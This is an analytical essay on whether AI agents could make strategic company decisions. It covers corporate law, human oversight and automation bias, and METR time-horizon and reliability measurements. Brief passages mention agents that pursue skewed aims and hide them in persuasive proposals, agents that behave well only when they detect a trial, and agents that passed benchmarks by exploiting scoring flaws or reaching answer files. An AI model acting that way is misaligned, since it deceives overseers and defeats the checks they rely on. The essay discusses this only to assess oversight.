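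A second reply is that researchers give agents harder work as the models improve. A three-hour task delegated in October may be harder than a three-hour task from March, so the success rates may understate progress. OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. However, people also learn what agents are good at and stop giving them other work, which would make progress look faster than it was. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise, and outsiders can't tell which effect is larger.

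Agents' results at work are also improving quickly. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. By the same rough method as before, the length of task they complete half the time grew from about 50 minutes to well over two hours in those seven months. But the length they complete 80% of the time grew only from about 13 minutes to 16 or 17. Naam similarly found that the 80% figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, agents will keep getting better at ambitious work while still making a fair number of mistakes on simple work.

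Agents with that record can still be very useful to someone who checks their work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports a small survey in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. A researcher can run four agents at once and keep only the good results. AI could therefore have sped up Anthropic's research as much as METR estimated even while agents were failing at many of their tasks. A company that closes one product line a year can't make that decision several times and keep the best result.

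The critics are right that test scores exaggerate what agents can do at work without supervision, though probably by less than Naam's comparison suggests. Their evidence supports the claim that agents aren't ready now much better than the claim that they won't be ready in a few years, because agents have improved on nearly every measure of real work that anyone has repeated. Even the workplace data mostly concern tasks whose results someone can check soon afterwards. OpenAI's classifier would have had to leave out a decision like the one about the bread machines.

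## The case that people will keep approval whatever agents can do

Some people expect companies to keep senior approval even if agents become better than any chief executive at choosing which products to sell. They think an approver mainly needs responsibility for the decision and the right to make it, and an agent gains neither by scoring well on tests. Their four arguments concern accountability, competing interests, the law and trust. Each could support the strong conclusion that an agent must not make the decision, or the weaker one that a named person must take responsibility for whatever the agent decides.

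### Who answers for the result

If closing the bread-machine line goes badly, the appliance company's shareholders can act against the people who approved it. The UK's *Companies Act 2006* lets shareholders remove a director by a simple majority vote, regardless of the director's contract. The company can also sue directors who breach their duties, and a court can disqualify someone from being a director of any UK company. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large US companies, usually lets shareholders remove directors without giving a reason. These penalties would have little effect on an agent, which has no money to pay damages and no career to lose.

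Some purposes of accountability, though, don't require a human decision-maker. People who suffer a loss mostly need compensation, which a company can pay whoever made the mistake. Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt wrong information about bereavement fares. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, reports that a tribunal in British Columbia awarded him $650.88 in damages because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had denied liability for the chatbot's information. Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, quotes the tribunal, which took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions and called this "a remarkable submission".

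The tribunal handles small claims, and other courts don't have to follow its decisions. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Still, a company that hoped to blame its agent would need a court to take a very different view. The ruling made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake, but it didn't require a person to approve the chatbot's answers.

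Accountability also lets a company remove a bad decision-maker, which is easier with an agent. The company could replace an agent in an afternoon, while a director removed by shareholders may still be entitled to compensation. Deterrence is harder to reproduce with an agent. A chief executive who could lose her job has a strong reason to check that a sales forecast covers the Christmas season. An agent might check just as carefully without that threat, but the company would be relying on the agent's training.

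Anyone who will take the blame for closing a £14 million product line will probably insist on seeing the proposal first. Accountability itself requires only that a named person answer for the agent's decisions, as chief executives already do for thousands of decisions that their staff make. Insurance could reduce the pressure to review smaller decisions. Delaware law already allows a company to protect itself against dishonest officers or representatives with a bond. An insurer could count the errors of an agent that pays invoices and use them to price similar cover, but it would have almost nothing to count for an agent that closes one product line a year.

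### Whose interests count

Even perfect forecasts would not settle some strategic decisions. Suppose the agent predicts that closing the bread-machine line would add £900,000 to annual profit and eliminate 60 jobs, while moving it to a smaller factory would add £300,000 and eliminate 20 jobs. The directors could all accept these predictions and still disagree about what to do, because they disagree about how much the company owes its workers.

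UK law leaves that choice to the directors. The *Companies Act 2006* requires each of them to act in the way they believe, in good faith, is most likely to make the company succeed for its shareholders. They must also consider the long term, employees, customers and suppliers, the community and environment, the company's reputation, and fairness between shareholders. The Act doesn't weight these considerations, so two honest directors could choose differently and both comply. They have this discretion because they hold an office from which shareholders can remove them, and an outsider would not gain the same right by being good at forecasting.

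A board could give the agent a rule in advance, but people often discover their priorities only when they face a particular case. Suppose the rule is to give up a job only if doing so adds at least £10,000 to annual profit. Closing the line adds £600,000 more a year than the smaller factory does and eliminates 40 more jobs, or £15,000 per job, so the agent would close it. The directors might change their minds, though, on learning that the company is the only large employer in the town.

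An instruction to buy the cheapest cardboard boxes that are strong enough may settle nearly everything about the purchase, but choosing the priorities can be most of a strategic decision. This argument therefore rules out more delegation than the one about accountability. An agent could work out how each option would affect the interests at stake, but someone with authority has to choose between those interests. Shareholders could vote to let an agent set the priorities, but its authority would come from their vote, and they could take it back.

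### What the law requires

Delaware law requires every company director to be human, so an agent can't sit on a board. But a company's business need only be managed "by or under the direction of" the board, which leaves directors a lot of room to delegate. The section on officers, such as the chief executive, doesn't explicitly require them to be human, although it is written as if every officer were a person.

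The UK rule is looser. A company needs only one human director, and the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* confirm that other companies can fill the remaining seats. In 2015 Parliament passed a stricter rule that would require every director to be human, with some exceptions, but the government has brought it into force only for limited purposes. The law firm Burness Paull's *Appointing and resigning company directors* confirms that corporate directors are still allowed. Even the looser rule excludes an agent, because software is neither a human nor a legal person. The appliance company could appoint a second company that followed an agent's advice, but that company would also need a human director.

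Legislatures could change the rules that require directors to be natural persons. The UK let companies serve as directors without restriction before the Companies Act 2006. A blog post from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2017) argues that natural-person rules prevent useful experiments with hiring a firm to do a board's job. But a firm, unlike an AI agent, can own assets and be sued, so lawmakers who wanted to let an agent serve as a director would first have to decide who would be responsible for its actions.

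The law is less clear on whether directors can let an agent decide for them. UK directors must exercise independent judgement, so a board that accepted everything an agent proposed would risk breaching that duty. Directors don't breach it by acting in a way the company's constitution authorises, so shareholders might be able to use the constitution to permit more delegation. Delaware is stricter about some decisions. For example, a board there generally can't delegate approval of a merger, even to a committee of its own members.

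EU law is stricter about decisions that affect individuals. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy association IAPP, explains that Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the sensitive areas that make a system high-risk, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. General business strategy isn't on the list. Article 14 would therefore probably cover an agent that chose which factory workers to dismiss, but not one that decided whether to close the bread-machine line.

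Article 14 doesn't apply yet. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the EU adopted in July, sets its start date as 2 December 2027 for systems used in the sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Article 14's requirement that people be able to oversee a system is also weaker than a requirement that they approve each of its decisions.

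Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions that other laws authorise, and people who expressly consent. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* adds that companies using an exception must protect people's rights, which may include letting them ask for a human to intervene. The workers at an EU factory could rely on Article 22, but it would not usually cover a decision about which products to sell.

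The UK has replaced Article 22 with its own Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. The EU could amend its version too. The European Commission proposed a change in a package to simplify digital rules, but member states' governments appeared to have dropped it from their March draft, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights group. Those governments agreed a negotiating position on 21 October, but the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*.

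None of these laws clearly stops the appliance company's board from letting an agent decide about bread machines, as long as the directors supervise it and remain responsible. The company's own approval schedule reserves the closure for the board, but the board could change that at its next meeting.

### Whether a skilled agent is loyal

A very capable agent could still pursue the wrong aims. Company law treats skill and loyalty separately for human directors. UK directors must be careful and competent, and they must also avoid conflicts of interest, refuse benefits from third parties and declare any personal interest in a deal. Even a brilliant director would be a poor choice to make a decision in which they had a secret financial interest.

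An agent could have a similar problem even without a secret factory. If its developers rewarded it for improving quarterly results, it might close the line to raise margins at once, even though the lost shelf space would hurt sales two years later. A more capable agent could make this harder to notice by writing a more convincing proposal. Even people who expect rapid progress, such as those at the AI Futures Project, aren't confident that developers can make superhuman AI researchers do what they intend.

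Companies already employ executives whose aims differ from their own, and they manage the risk with audits, spending limits and bonuses tied to long-term results. Audits and spending limits would work on agents as well, and a company could ask an agent from another developer to criticise each proposal. But many companies may use the same model, so a flaw in its aims could affect all of them at once. Good behaviour in a trial would also prove little if the agent could detect the trial.

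Naming a responsible person doesn't solve this problem, because a chief executive who can't see that a forecast is skewed doesn't protect the company by signing it. Distrust is therefore a good reason not to delegate hard-to-reverse decisions at all, but only until someone finds a dependable way to check an agent's aims. Safety research could eventually provide one, but it couldn't settle how much a company owes its workers.

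### When the signature stays and the decision moves

The most serious objection to all four arguments is that a company can keep requiring senior approval for every decision that needs it now and still let its agents decide in practice. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. A chief executive could keep formal authority and lose real authority without anyone changing the company's approval rules.

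Suppose an agent reviews the appliance company's 40 product lines and recommends closing one. By the time the chief executive sees the proposal, the agent has chosen which line to discuss, which alternatives to mention and which evidence to include. She has an hour to read it, while the agent has read every sales record. If she approves the closure and it fails, she can explain that she followed the best analysis available, but if she rejects it and the line keeps losing money, she has to explain why she overruled the agent. After twenty good proposals, she may stop checking the supporting evidence.

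Better agents could make this worse. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an "accuracy-trust paradox" in which people trust accurate systems more, and people who trust a system more are less likely to notice when it fails. The AI Act requires providers to help overseers become aware of this tendency, known as automation bias, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the requirement as difficult to enforce. Being aware of the bias also wouldn't give the chief executive more time to review a decision.

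Delaware law may encourage companies to have people sign off on decisions with little checking. It protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. An AI agent is none of these, so its report might not qualify. Directors would be safer if an officer presented the agent's analysis, so they have a reason to want the officer's name on it even if the officer hasn't examined it closely.

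People who expect approval to last can answer that boards have always depended on staff who know more than they do. The right to refuse matters as long as somebody at the company still knows enough about the business to see when to use it. A chief executive who has approved fifty proposals can reject the next one, and a board can take away an agent's powers.

They can also point out that courts sometimes look beyond who formally made a decision. The German credit agency SCHUFA calculated scores that banks used when deciding whether to lend. Formally, SCHUFA only supplied information and the bank made the decision, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank drew strongly on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern that companies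 could otherwise get around the law, and reports that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. By the same reasoning, a manager who signs every list of dismissals an agent produces may not count as having made those decisions.

The ruling protects individuals, so it wouldn't help with the bread machines. UK company law calls an outsider whose instructions the directors habitually follow a "shadow director", and applies directors' duties to that person as far as possible. An agent can't be a shadow director because it isn't a legal person. If the board simply did what the agent recommended, the directors would still have to answer for it.

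An agent might in practice make decisions that it cannot legally make, and it might not make decisions that the law allows it to make.

| Decision | Could an agent legally make it alone? | Who might decide in fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for cardboard boxes | Yes, if the company authorises it | The agent |
| Closing the bread-machine line | Possibly, if the board delegates the choice and supervises the agent | The directors, if they don't want to take the blame for a choice they didn't make |
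| Dismissing particular workers at an EU factory | Usually not | The agent, if a manager approves its lists unread |
| Approving a merger of a Delaware company | No | The agent, if the directors always follow its advice |

Mergers and dismissals will probably need human signatures for years, since legislatures would have to act to remove the requirement. But the requirement is much weaker evidence that people will actually make the decisions. That depends on whether the people who sign have time to examine a proposal, know enough to find its faults without the agent's help, and have a boss who won't punish them for saying no.

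## How fast agents' error rates are falling

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail at most long tasks. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the whole task. Its chance of finishing an N-step task correctly is then p^N. An agent that gets 99% of steps right will correctly finish a 10-step task about 90% of the time, a 69-step task slightly less than half the time, and a 300-step task about 5% of the time.

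If the appliance company's agent needs 100 steps to prepare the case for closing the bread-machine line, and the company wants a 99% chance that every step is right, the agent can make no more than about one mistake per 10,000 steps. Small reductions in the error rate allow much longer tasks. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises the length of task the agent can finish half the time from 69 steps to about 690. If the error rate falls by a steady percentage, the length of task an agent can do therefore grows exponentially.

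The true success rate can be higher than p^N, because a typo in a slide doesn't ruin a proposal and agents sometimes repair their own mistakes. It can be lower if one early misunderstanding causes a string of later errors. It also isn't obvious what counts as a step. For these reasons, researchers mostly measure success on whole tasks.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks that software can grade, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it released in early 2026 had 228 tasks, which would take a person from about a second to more than 20 hours each.

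For each task, METR calculates the geometric mean of the times skilled people took to complete it. A single slow time distorts this mean less than it would an ordinary average. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. If METR has no time from a successful attempt, a researcher estimates how long the task would take.

Next, the agent attempts every task several times, usually six or eight. Each attempt passes or fails. Reviewers look for attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and METR rescores those where necessary.

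METR then fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a large β, the agent completes nearly all tasks shorter than its horizon and almost none that are longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another, so that a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

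Finally, METR repeats the whole calculation on random resamples of the tasks and attempts. The spread of the answers gives a confidence interval.

### A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a 3.6-month doubling time and a 27-hour horizon, both measured on a new set of tasks, some of which would take people far longer than the old ones. METR had good reason to replace the old set, since none of its tasks was longer than 30 hours and the best models could already do most of them.

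METR's estimate of the doubling time has depended on both the period and the tasks:

| Period | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original set of 170 | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | Original set of 170 | 165 days |
| Since 2023 | Expanded set of 228 | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | Original set of 170 | 109 days |
| Since 2024 | Expanded set of 228 | 89 days |
| November 2026 update | New, harder set | About 110 days |

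Progress has clearly sped up since 2019, but some of the differences in the table come from the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its set of tasks in early 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made the trend steeper even though the models had not changed.

A rough check gives a slightly slower pace than the November figure. METR measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models in March 2025, at 60 minutes on its expanded set of tasks. Going from one hour to 27 hours takes about 4.75 doublings, and 20 months passed between the two reports, so each doubling took about 4.2 months. The change of tasks could easily explain the difference.

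Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in time horizons, then about tenfold a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of companies' spending on computing power. Growth had not slowed by November.

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it had, those tasks would look shorter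 than they are, and horizons would have grown faster than METR reported.

Human times are especially uncertain for long tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the expanded set that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry calculated that 80% of individual human attempts were within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than their listed times, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated. Barry thought that correcting for such errors might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, but he could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

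The choice of tasks mattered even more, and by itself often gave the older estimates a confidence interval of a factor of two in each direction. An interval that wide around 27 hours would run from about 13 to 54 hours. When Barry removed the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 12 hours to just over seven, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

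### From half the time to 99% of the time

Many businesses would need success rates far above 50%. Rearranging METR's formula gives the length of task an agent completes at any success rate p:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

With a 50% horizon of 27 hours and an illustrative β of 0.8, the 80% horizon is 27 × (1/0.80 − 1)^(1/β) = 27 × 0.25^1.25 ≈ 27 × 0.177, or about 4.8 hours. The same calculation gives a 99% horizon of about five minutes.

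Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a different model in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes it as a constant hazard, or chance of failure, for every minute the task would take a person. The agent then has a half-life, so if it completes 27-hour tasks half the time, it completes 54-hour tasks a quarter of the time. The arithmetic is the same as p^N, with minutes in place of steps. Ord found that the model explained METR's original data well.

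Both models start from the same 27 hours, but they diverge as the required success rate rises:

| Success rate | METR's curve, β = 0.8 | Ord's constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 4.8 hours | 8.7 hours |
| 95% | 41 minutes | 2 hours |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 24 minutes |

A company might want an agent that can do a 40-hour week's work correctly 99% of the time. On METR's curve, the 99% horizon would have to grow from five minutes to 40 hours, which is almost nine doublings. If the current pace continues, that would take about 32 months, and such an agent would arrive in mid-2029. On Ord's model, it would take fewer than seven doublings, or about 24 months, and the agent would arrive in late 2028.

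Both dates are very uncertain because they depend on the doubling time and on β. If the doubling time returned to the 196 days that METR measured for 2019 to 2025, the wait on METR's curve would be 57 months instead of 32. Zhao's estimates of β for ten leading models in METR's expanded data range from about 0.6 to 1.0. A β of 1.0 would give a 99% horizon of 16 minutes today and a wait of 26 months, while a β of 0.6 would give 46 seconds and 42 months.

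The calculation also assumes that β stays the same as h grows, which may not be true. Zhao estimates that the 50% horizon more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, from 4.9 to 11.1 hours, but that β fell from 0.80 to 0.61. With those values, the formula gives an 80% horizon that rose only from 52 minutes to a little over an hour, and a 99% horizon that fell from about 57 seconds to about 20.

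Opus 4.6 probably wasn't that much worse at simple tasks. Barry found that METR's curve is very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks. When he changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, although its results had only improved, because without failures on short tasks the fitted curve dropped more steeply on long ones. Barry also found that a single β for all models predicted unseen results better than a separate one for each, which suggests that many of the differences in β are noise.

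The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend. That is a reasonable guess, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon to check it against. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. An agent would need to pass about 300 tasks in a row before a tester could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 1%, and METR's expanded set had only 228 tasks of all lengths.

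Doublings also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long tasks take people with how hard they are for AI. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Beyond that, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. An agent that reached 99% on five-minute tasks might soon do the same on half-hour tasks, and then improve more slowly. For the same reason, the difference between five minutes and 24 is not very informative.

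### Whether the risk changes during a task

Ord's model and METR's curve also differ on very long tasks. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete a 270-hour task about 0.1% of the time on Ord's model and about 14% of the time on METR's curve with β at 0.8.

The difference depends on the hazard rate, the chance that the agent fails in the next stretch of a task given that it has not failed so far. Ord assumed this rate is constant. If it falls as the task goes on, an agent that gets through the first few hours has a good chance of finishing. A company would then want to review the agent's work early. If the rate rises, perhaps because small mistakes accumulate, the company would do better to break long jobs into short ones and check each piece.

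In January 2026 Fergus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times. The curve's shape parameter is one if the hazard is constant and less than one if the hazard appears to fall. Hamilton got between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. The following month Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents probably don't have a half-life, and that their hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

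Zhao objects that METR's curve compares different tasks, so it can't show what happens during any one of them. At a hypothetical company, half of the tasks involve familiar spreadsheets, where the agent has a half-life of 100 hours. The other half involve an old, badly documented stock system, where its half-life is one hour. The hazard is constant during each task.

| Length of task | Success on spreadsheets | Success on the stock system | Success overall |
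|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99% | 50% | 75% |
| 10 hours | 93% | 0.1% | 47% |
| 20 hours | 87% | Almost 0% | 44% |

Overall success drops by 25 percentage points in the first hour, but by only three points between 10 and 20 hours. The decline slows because the agent has already failed nearly all the stock-system tasks by then, and the remaining successes are all on spreadsheets. The right-hand column is therefore misleading on its own, because it makes the hazard appear to fall steeply as a task goes on.

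Zhao proved that this can happen with any curve of METR's type if β is 1 or less. A mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard can produce exactly the same curve, and so can tasks with rising hazards. With β at 0.8, a falling, a constant and a rising hazard all fit equally well, and collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't help tell them apart. Ord had seen part of the problem in 2025, when he noted that averaging over tasks with different hazards would make the overall hazard appear to fall.

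A tester can learn whether the hazard rises or falls during a task by comparing how often an agent succeeds at both of two attempts at a short task with how often it succeeds at a single attempt at a task twice as long. If the hazard is constant, the two rates are the same. In the example above, the agent has a 62% chance of succeeding at both attempts at a one-hour task, and the same chance of succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the hazard falls during a task, the two one-hour attempts are riskier, because the agent has to get through the riskier early part twice. If the hazard rises, the two one-hour attempts are safer.

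Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual attempts and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In METR's original data, the results pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models. The expanded data were less clear. Three of the five leading models that Zhao could test on attempts from separate batches showed a rising hazard, but none of the ten leading models did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

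These results undermine Ord's revised view more than they establish the opposite. They depend on assumptions that Zhao could not verify, such as that an agent's repeated attempts are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even if the results are genuine, they could arise because mistakes accumulate during a task or because a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to cut the same task off at several lengths and run each version many times.

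### When the same agent gets a different result

Repeated runs also test an agent's consistency, which a company would care about directly. If an agent pays an invoice correctly today, the finance director wants it to pay an identical one correctly tomorrow.

METR's data are fairly encouraging because an agent's repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result, and a manager can plan around that pattern. GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, attempted tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It passed every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao reports Nguyen and Fithian's finding that the attempts all passed or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

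Inconsistency still limits the length of the tasks that agents can complete reliably. Zhao also cites a calculation by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría of how long a task can be if an agent must have at least a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts. That length was about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. If the same ratio held, an agent's 27-hour horizon would fall to between 11 and 12 hours.

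The most detailed study of consistency comes from Princeton. Rabanser and colleagues split reliability into four dimensions and measured them with 12 metrics:

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Result; mix of actions; order of actions; time and money used |
| Robustness | Does it cope with changed conditions? | Broken tools; altered data formats; reworded instructions |
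| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Calibration; discrimination; a score that combines them |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | How often it breaks a rule; how serious the breach is |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates a customer-service desk where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

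Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made the agent's tools fail 20% of the time. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. They left safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster.

Over 18 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents coped well with broken tools, but some did noticeably worse when researchers rephrased a request. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task. On τ-bench, agents broke rules most often by getting charges and refunds wrong, which is a concern for anyone planning to let an agent pay invoices.

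Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has since added newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. These were clearly more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

The most accurate agent was weak at discrimination, the ability to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. It scored 0.54, which means that, given one of its successes and one of its failures, it had been more confident about the success only 54% of the time. A chief executive who used that agent's confidence to decide which proposals to read closely would do little better than picking them at random. Calibration has improved across recent models, but an agent can be well calibrated on average and still be unable to tell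 its good work from its bad.

The tracker also corrects a mistake in the original study's formula for consistency of results, which gave a task zero unless all five attempts agreed. The new formula is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds four times out of five now scores 0.36 on that task, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. The four most accurate agents score between 0.81 and 0.87 overall. An agent would score about 0.85 if its attempts split four to one on about a quarter of tasks and all agreed on the rest. That is too erratic for accounting work, but less alarming than the original figures.

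The Princeton team also fixed some loopholes. On GAIA, some agents had visited websites that listed the answers, and the answers were also in a folder that agents could open.

An agent that fails consistently still scores well on consistency, which is why the least accurate agent on the tracker has the fifth-best consistency of results. Most agents were already almost perfectly robust to broken tools, so that score could hardly improve. The gains in accuracy and reliability are also closer when measured as reductions in the distance from a perfect score. From the agent with the lowest reliability to the one with the highest, the error rate falls from 83% to 25%, a cut of about 70%, and the shortfall in reliability falls from 0.31 to 0.13, a cut of nearly 60%. The tracker also predates GPT-6.2 Astra and other recent models. Still, the weak discrimination is hard to attribute to the scale.

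### Which errors are falling

Error rates are falling very fast on long tasks with checkable answers. If horizons keep growing tenfold a year and β stays at 0.8, an agent that now fails half of 27-hour tasks will fail about 14% of them a year from now, and its error rate on one-hour tasks will drop from about 7% to 1%. Under Ord's model, the one-hour error rate would drop from 2.5% to about 0.25%.

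Those forecasts apply to tasks like METR's. On workplace tasks, OpenAI's agents have improved much more slowly on short jobs than on long ones. The β estimates for the newest models in METR's expanded data show the same difference, though less clearly. Developers may have had less reason to work on the last few failures in easy tasks, since agents raise their scores on most benchmarks by solving something new. Rabanser and colleagues note that calibration and safety did improve, and suggest that consistency and discrimination might too if developers made them explicit targets.

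Strategic decisions have no error rate to track. METR has begun to test judgement, and Newsroom America reports that models are still weaker at it than at coding, but even those tests don't cover decisions whose results take years to appear. Showing an error rate below 1% would also require 300 results without an error, more than a company with 40 product lines could collect.

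## Whether agents notice and repair their own mistakes

An agent that makes mistakes can still produce good work if it corrects them in time. The appliance company's agent might leave Christmas sales out of its bread-machine forecast, see that the total doesn't match last year's accounts, and add the missing sales before anyone reads the proposal. Self-correction means that an agent finds and fixes its own mistake without anyone pointing it out. The simplest calculations of how errors compound assume that this never happens.

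To correct itself, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, find where the mistake entered, and repair both the mistake and everything that depends on it. In the Christmas example, the agent notices that the totals don't match and traces the gap to a spreadsheet that stops in November. It then has to redo the forecast, the profit estimate and perhaps the recommendation.

An agent won't search for a mistake it doesn't suspect, so its detection rate limits how many mistakes it can locate and repair. Suppose an agent detects 30% of its mistakes, locates 80% of those it detects, and repairs 90% of those it locates. It then corrects 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 22%, of its mistakes. Locating and repairing every detected mistake would raise that only to 30%, while doubling the detection rate would raise it to 43%.

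### How long an agent stays off course

A simple model shows how much recovery matters. At every step the agent is either on course or off course. If it is on course, it goes wrong with probability q. If it is off course, it recovers with probability r. Over a long task the two movements balance, so the share of time on course multiplied by q equals the share off course multiplied by r. This gives:

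share of time off course = q / (q + r)

If q, the agent's chance of going wrong, is 0.02 and r, its chance of recovering, is 0.1, the agent is off course 17% of the time. Raising r fivefold to 0.5 cuts that to 4%. The developer could get the same improvement by cutting q to a fifth, or 0.004, because only the ratio between q and r matters.

The formula applies only if the agent can undo every mistake. If one mistake in ten is permanent, an agent with q = 0.02 has about an 18% chance of making at least one permanent mistake in 100 steps, however quickly it fixes the others.

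Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide real values for q and r in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They used records that label each step of an agent's work as correct or incorrect, and calculated how often a wrong step followed a correct one and how often it followed another wrong one.

| Type of work | q | r | Share of steps off course, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
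| Software engineering | 0.03 | 0.60 | 5% |
| Computer use | 0.05 | 0.42 | 11% |

These values overstate how well agents recover. A sensible step counts as correct even if it builds on an earlier mistake, so a good chart of a bad forecast would count. In 84% of the failed runs in these two fields, the last step looked correct on its own. Rahman and colleagues therefore also measured how often agents completed the task after their first mistake, and found that they did in only 30.5% of runs.

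An agent can also become less likely to recover as it gets more confused. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models and recorded "meltdowns", in which an agent may repeat itself, contradict what it has already seen or invent results. The strongest models had the most, in up to 19% of runs. The researchers think stronger models are more prone to meltdowns because they attempt more ambitious plans.

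### What has changed since 2023

Early language models were poor at judging their own answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to answer a question, review the answer and try again. GPT-4's score on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's score on a test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

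The researchers then let the models revise only their wrong answers, and GPT-4's maths score rose to 97.5%. So the model could correct some of its mistakes but couldn't identify which answers were wrong. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test, so a four-point fall is eight questions, but the other models' scores also fell.

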